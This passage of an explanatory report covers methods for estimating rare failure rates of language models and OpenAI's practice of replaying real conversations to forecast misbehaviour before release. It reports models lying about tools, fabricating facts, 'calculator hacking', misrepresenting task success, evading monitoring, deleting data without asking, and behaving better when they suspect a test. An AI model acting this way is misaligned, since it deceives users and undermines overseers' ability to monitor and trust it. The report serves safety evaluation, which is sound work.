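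The estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise than ordinary sampling. A harmfulness score is not very informative for the first few words of an answer, so Liu and colleagues group answers by the model's internal activity at first and switch to the score later.

One test of this method used a small story-writing model that continued one prompt with a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version was as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many answers. A version that used only the score was as precise as ordinary sampling with 0.38 times as many, so it was worse than ordinary sampling with the same number of answers. Random grouping was worse still.

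When failures are this rare, a twofold gain still leaves the estimates imprecise. Each run used 14,336 answers, and even with the best version the estimates typically varied between runs by about 1.6 times the true rate. The average over 40 runs came within 4 percent of the direct count, but the direct count was based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so agreement this close was partly luck. Angell and colleagues' method was less precise than ordinary sampling on this prompt, judging by the variation that Liu and colleagues report.

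Weighted ensembles also produced closer estimates than the competing methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. But some of those failures were not rare. The model gave harmful answers to one disinformation request 2.6 percent of the time, and at that rate 1,024 ordinary answers would give about as precise an estimate as 1,024 from the ensemble.

The ensembles guided by internal activity showed their clearest advantage when the researchers changed the definition of failure after the tests. The researchers first counted only the most toxic stories, then lowered the threshold until the true rate was 6.6 times as high. When they reused the original samples, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58 percent too low, because it had concentrated on the worst stories and seldom produced the milder ones. The ensembles' estimates were off by about 2 percent or less. A developer whose safety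 rules change often might accept a smaller gain in speed in exchange for estimates that stay accurate when the definition changes.

### Scoring an estimate of something rare

Comparing these methods requires a score, and ordinary scores work badly for tiny probabilities. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of three times that rate has four times the squared error of an estimate of zero. A method that always estimated zero would therefore score better than one that was roughly right. Scores based on ratios avoid this problem, but they penalize an estimate of zero infinitely.

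ARC dealt with estimates of zero by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer estimating an unknown rate can't do. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, so developers can score estimates without adjusting them. The score is also "proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

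The score has a setting for how much more it penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate by the same factor. This setting can change which method scores better. Suppose estimator A is five times too low for half of the failures and five times too high for the rest, while estimator B is always eight times too high. The first score in the table is the squared logarithm of the error, and the second is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. Lower is better for both.

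| Estimator | Both directions cost the same | Underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 4.3 | 1.2 |

Parulekar and Liu tested a new method on ARC's problems. It moves the model's internal activity towards the target token in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Its estimates were more scattered than those from ARC's method of fitting a distribution to the activity, but they were centred closer to the truth, while ARC's tended to be too high. The new method generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, but ARC's scored better when underestimates were penalised much more. Importance sampling over inputs, which had performed best in ARC's comparison, often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

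Counting how many estimates fall within a factor of three doesn't distinguish underestimates from overestimates. Among Reichherzer and colleagues' functions, one estimate was eight times too low and another was five times too high, and each counts as one miss. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should worry more about the underestimate.

Any such score also requires a true rate for comparison. Researchers can measure that rate only for failures common enough to count, so the evidence is weakest for the rarest failures, where developers most need an estimate.

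### What the developer must already have

All these methods require developers to define the failure before testing begins, in a form that a program or another model can apply to thousands of answers. When the true failure rate is small, mistakes in applying the definition can make the estimate far too high. In the first example, 900 of the 1,000 answers from the altered model were ordinary, each with a weight of about 1.1. If the program or model judging the answers wrongly flagged one of these as a failure, the estimate would rise from 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 1,000.

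The methods also need access that most outsiders lack. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, and reversing a fine-tune requires the token probabilities of two versions of the model. A weighted ensemble that groups answers only by their harmfulness score needs no internal access, but that version did worse than ordinary sampling on the toxic stories.

Except for the experiments on random inputs, these studies estimated failure rates for particular prompts. Even a very precise estimate for one prompt can miss most of the failures. Suppose users send a prompt a million times a day and the model fails on it once in 100,000 times, causing 10 failures a day. If they also send a differently worded version 10,000 times a day and the model fails on it once in 100 times, that version causes 100 failures a day.

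## Replaying real conversations before release

A company that already runs a chatbot has a record of its conversations with users, which shows what they ask and how often. In deployment simulation, the company gives the same conversations to an unreleased model and counts its failures to forecast how often it will fail after release. Once the model is released, the company can count the same failures in real use and check the forecast.

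*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations before releasing a model, and how well this worked for GPT-5.4 and three earlier models.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
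2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of failure, grade the replies, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

If 20 of 200,000 replayed conversations end in a false claim about a tool, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. This rate needs no conversion because the mix of conversations roughly matches real use. The simulation stops after one reply because the user's next message responded to the old model's answer. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

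Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, outside programs that call the model, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover failures in those uses.

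Of the 20 categories tracked, 11 concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished a task it had not done.

### Predicting a rise or a fall

OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than its predecessor, a developer might expect more failures in real use. Williams and colleagues compared predictions from these prompts with those from the simulation in 13 cases where the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases (92 percent), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 percent).

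The difficult prompts can mislead developers about whether a failure is becoming more common. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of failures involving help with violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on those prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. The simulation correctly forecast a fall, from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000.

Extremism accounts for part of the gap between the two methods. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in this category, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test predicted neither a rise nor a fall. In the other ten cases, replaying conversations was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times.

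A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so they can't tell which forecasts deserve 92 percent confidence. With small changes included, the simulation's forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4. The other nine came from retrospective tests on earlier models, but a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the 92 percent as a result of the GPT-5.4 study.

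### Assuming that nothing changes

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
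| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI would have learned from the simulation that lying about tools was about to triple. But the simulation predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by more than half, when in fact that rate rose by a fifth.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across all the releases, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91. For GPT-5.4, though, a developer could have done about as well by copying GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error of that method is also a factor of 1.5, and its correlation is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the simulation. Some of these failures are more than 100 times as common as others, so anyone who knows roughly how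 common each one was last time will get a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues had preregistered a comparison of the two methods. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the count they later observed. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three.

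A few common failures dominate this average. The simulation would have beaten the old rate if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have trailed it by much more without its success at predicting lying about tools. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Grouping the categories this way favors each method in one group, because using the old rate amounts to forecasting no change, which works well where little changed and poorly where much did.

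Nine of the 20 forecasts missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

### A forecast revised after release

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the real rates. They therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the outcomes, but these forecasts came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

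They later found two mistakes. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. A calculation error had also weakened the estimates based on difficult prompts. The table shows the p-values at each stage, with lower values favouring the simulation.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
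|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before seeing the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that OpenAI had at release did not beat either alternative at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The final p-value of 0.047 is just under that threshold, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

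### The forecast that was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release, and their automated search found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it in advance. This was a rather easy test, because the behaviour was fairly common. It was also the only such test, because they knew of no other new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT over these releases.

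By GPT-5.4 the behaviour was on the list, and the simulation forecast that its rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The rate rose to 35.2. For a chatbot sending a billion replies a day, the forecast would mean 17,000 cases a day and the real rate 352,000. Assuming no change would have given 110,000, also too low but much closer.

Chance can't explain why the estimate was so low. The estimated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to about three cases in 200,000 replayed conversations, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70.

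To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates:

- GPT-5.4's rate when it answered old GPT-5.2 conversations in the simulator, which was the forecast
- its rate when it answered its own users' conversations in the simulator
- its rate in real use.

The first two rates come from the same simulator, so a difference between them comes from a change in the conversations. The last two come from the same kind of conversations, so a difference comes from the simulator. The two factors multiply to give the total error, so they can cancel. For example, if the simulator halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast looks perfect.

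With a perfect simulator, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulator must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much it helped.

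A developer can check for this kind of error before a release by using the current model to replay its own conversations. The replay should reproduce the model's known failure rates, and if it doesn't, the error comes from the simulator.

Changes in what users send mattered less here, but the conditions were favourable because the models were successive versions of one product and the GPT-5.2 conversations ended less than six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. Failure rates often changed as much over the months one model was in use as they did between models, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of the drift. Williams and colleagues concluded that they might have got better results using only the most recent conversations. They don't claim that the method would still work after a sudden change in what the model can do.

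### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, because a strict or lenient grader affects both sides, but it also means the study tests forecasts of what GPT-5 will flag.

Suppose a model lies in 20 of every 100,000 replies and the grader catches half of the lies. The forecast and the measured rate are both 10, so the forecast looks perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. A developer can detect this only by checking the grader separately, for example against people's judgements. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, and they acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

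To detect several kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. For instance, the grader counts a fabricated fact when the reasoning shows the model knew the statement was untrue. If a later model writes down less of its reasoning, the forecast and the measured rate could both fall even though the model lies as often as before.

### Why replayed conversations don't look like tests

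A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ordinary tests are easy to recognise because they contain exam-style questions or requests to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation comes from a real user and has few such signs. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of each kind of ordinary test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

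That experiment shows only what a model can detect when asked. In its own reasoning, without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 26.8 percent of tests designed to tempt it into scheming, 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones. A reply to the forum post suggests that the rate was lower in replayed conversations than in real ones because tools also fail unexpectedly in real use, which can make a model suspicious.

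### Replaying work with tools

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions, such as editing files or calling other services, before it replies. Letting an unreleased model repeat that work on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses.

To make the responses realistic, this second model can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. In a test, a judge, also a model, saw a real piece of work next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them.

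Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given Codex, the company's coding agent. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its failure rates were close to the real ones. The simulation also predicted that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI has since used the method in deciding on a major release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this result as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

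A difference this large is very unlikely to be luck, although with so few flags the true reduction could be anything from about 30 to 70 percent. Comparing two models on the same tasks also avoids some of the trouble with calculator hacking, because a simulator that halves both models' rates leaves the ratio unchanged. The absolute rates would still be too low. Astra's was about 1 task in 1,600, or about 630 flagged tasks per million.

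The monitor found no cases at its highest severity level, which covers harmful actions that are part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks.

Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work, which came from several models. Astra might therefore have behaved well because it suspected a test. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model's reasoning showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. The check misses any suspicion a model didn't write down, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

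Replays still arouse less suspicion than invented scenarios. In tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research, Astra voiced suspicion in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it reasoned.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates of 19 kinds of failure.

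The forecasts from WildChat were rough, but better than the age of the data would suggest. About 95 percent were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. Replaying the old conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the real rate, though the original conversations contained none.

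WildChat did much worse on the six kinds of failure most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the other categories. This can't be a ratio of average errors, because they also give an average of only 3.6 across eight categories that include these six. But a separate statistical measure also showed significantly larger errors. WildChat probably did worse here because it contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting.

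Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. GPT-5.4 might favour models from OpenAI, its own developer. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and might favour them too. The ranking doesn't show how often the other companies' models fail in real use, because Sheahan and Carroll had no real-use failure rates for those models.

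Public records of agents at work could fill part of the gap. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public SWE-chat collection. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2 percent. Zhang did not replay the sessions with a new model, but other researchers could try to if they can reconstruct the code each agent was working on.

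### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays would produce one failure on average and none 37 percent of the time.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would have only a 2 percent chance of appearing in 200,000 replays. If it did appear, the developer would estimate a rate 50 times too high. Thirty million replays would probably include the failure, but a grader that wrongly flags 1 reply in 100,000 would add 300 false cases, making the three real ones hard to find.

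Searching real replies after release has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies and found none. They assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average in a sample of that size, with only about a 1-in-200 chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If their assumption holds, the search could rule out new kinds at least that common. At a billion replies a day, a new kind slightly rarer than that would still occur more than 28,000 times a day.

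For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10 million conversations, and a quick filter marks 1 conversation in 1,000 as risky, including all those with the failure. The failure rate among the marked conversations is then 1 in 10,000, so 200,000 replays would produce about 20 failures. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. The developer would have to screen 200 million messages to find that many marked conversations. ChatGPT received about that many every two hours in mid-2025, though only part of that traffic is eligible for replay.

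If the filter misses some risky conversations, the estimate will probably be too low. Old conversations also contain no requests for a tool that didn't exist yet, so developers can't use them to measure how often the model will misuse it, however they sample them. A staged release would supply such requests, but an early stage may be too small or too short to reveal a rare failure.
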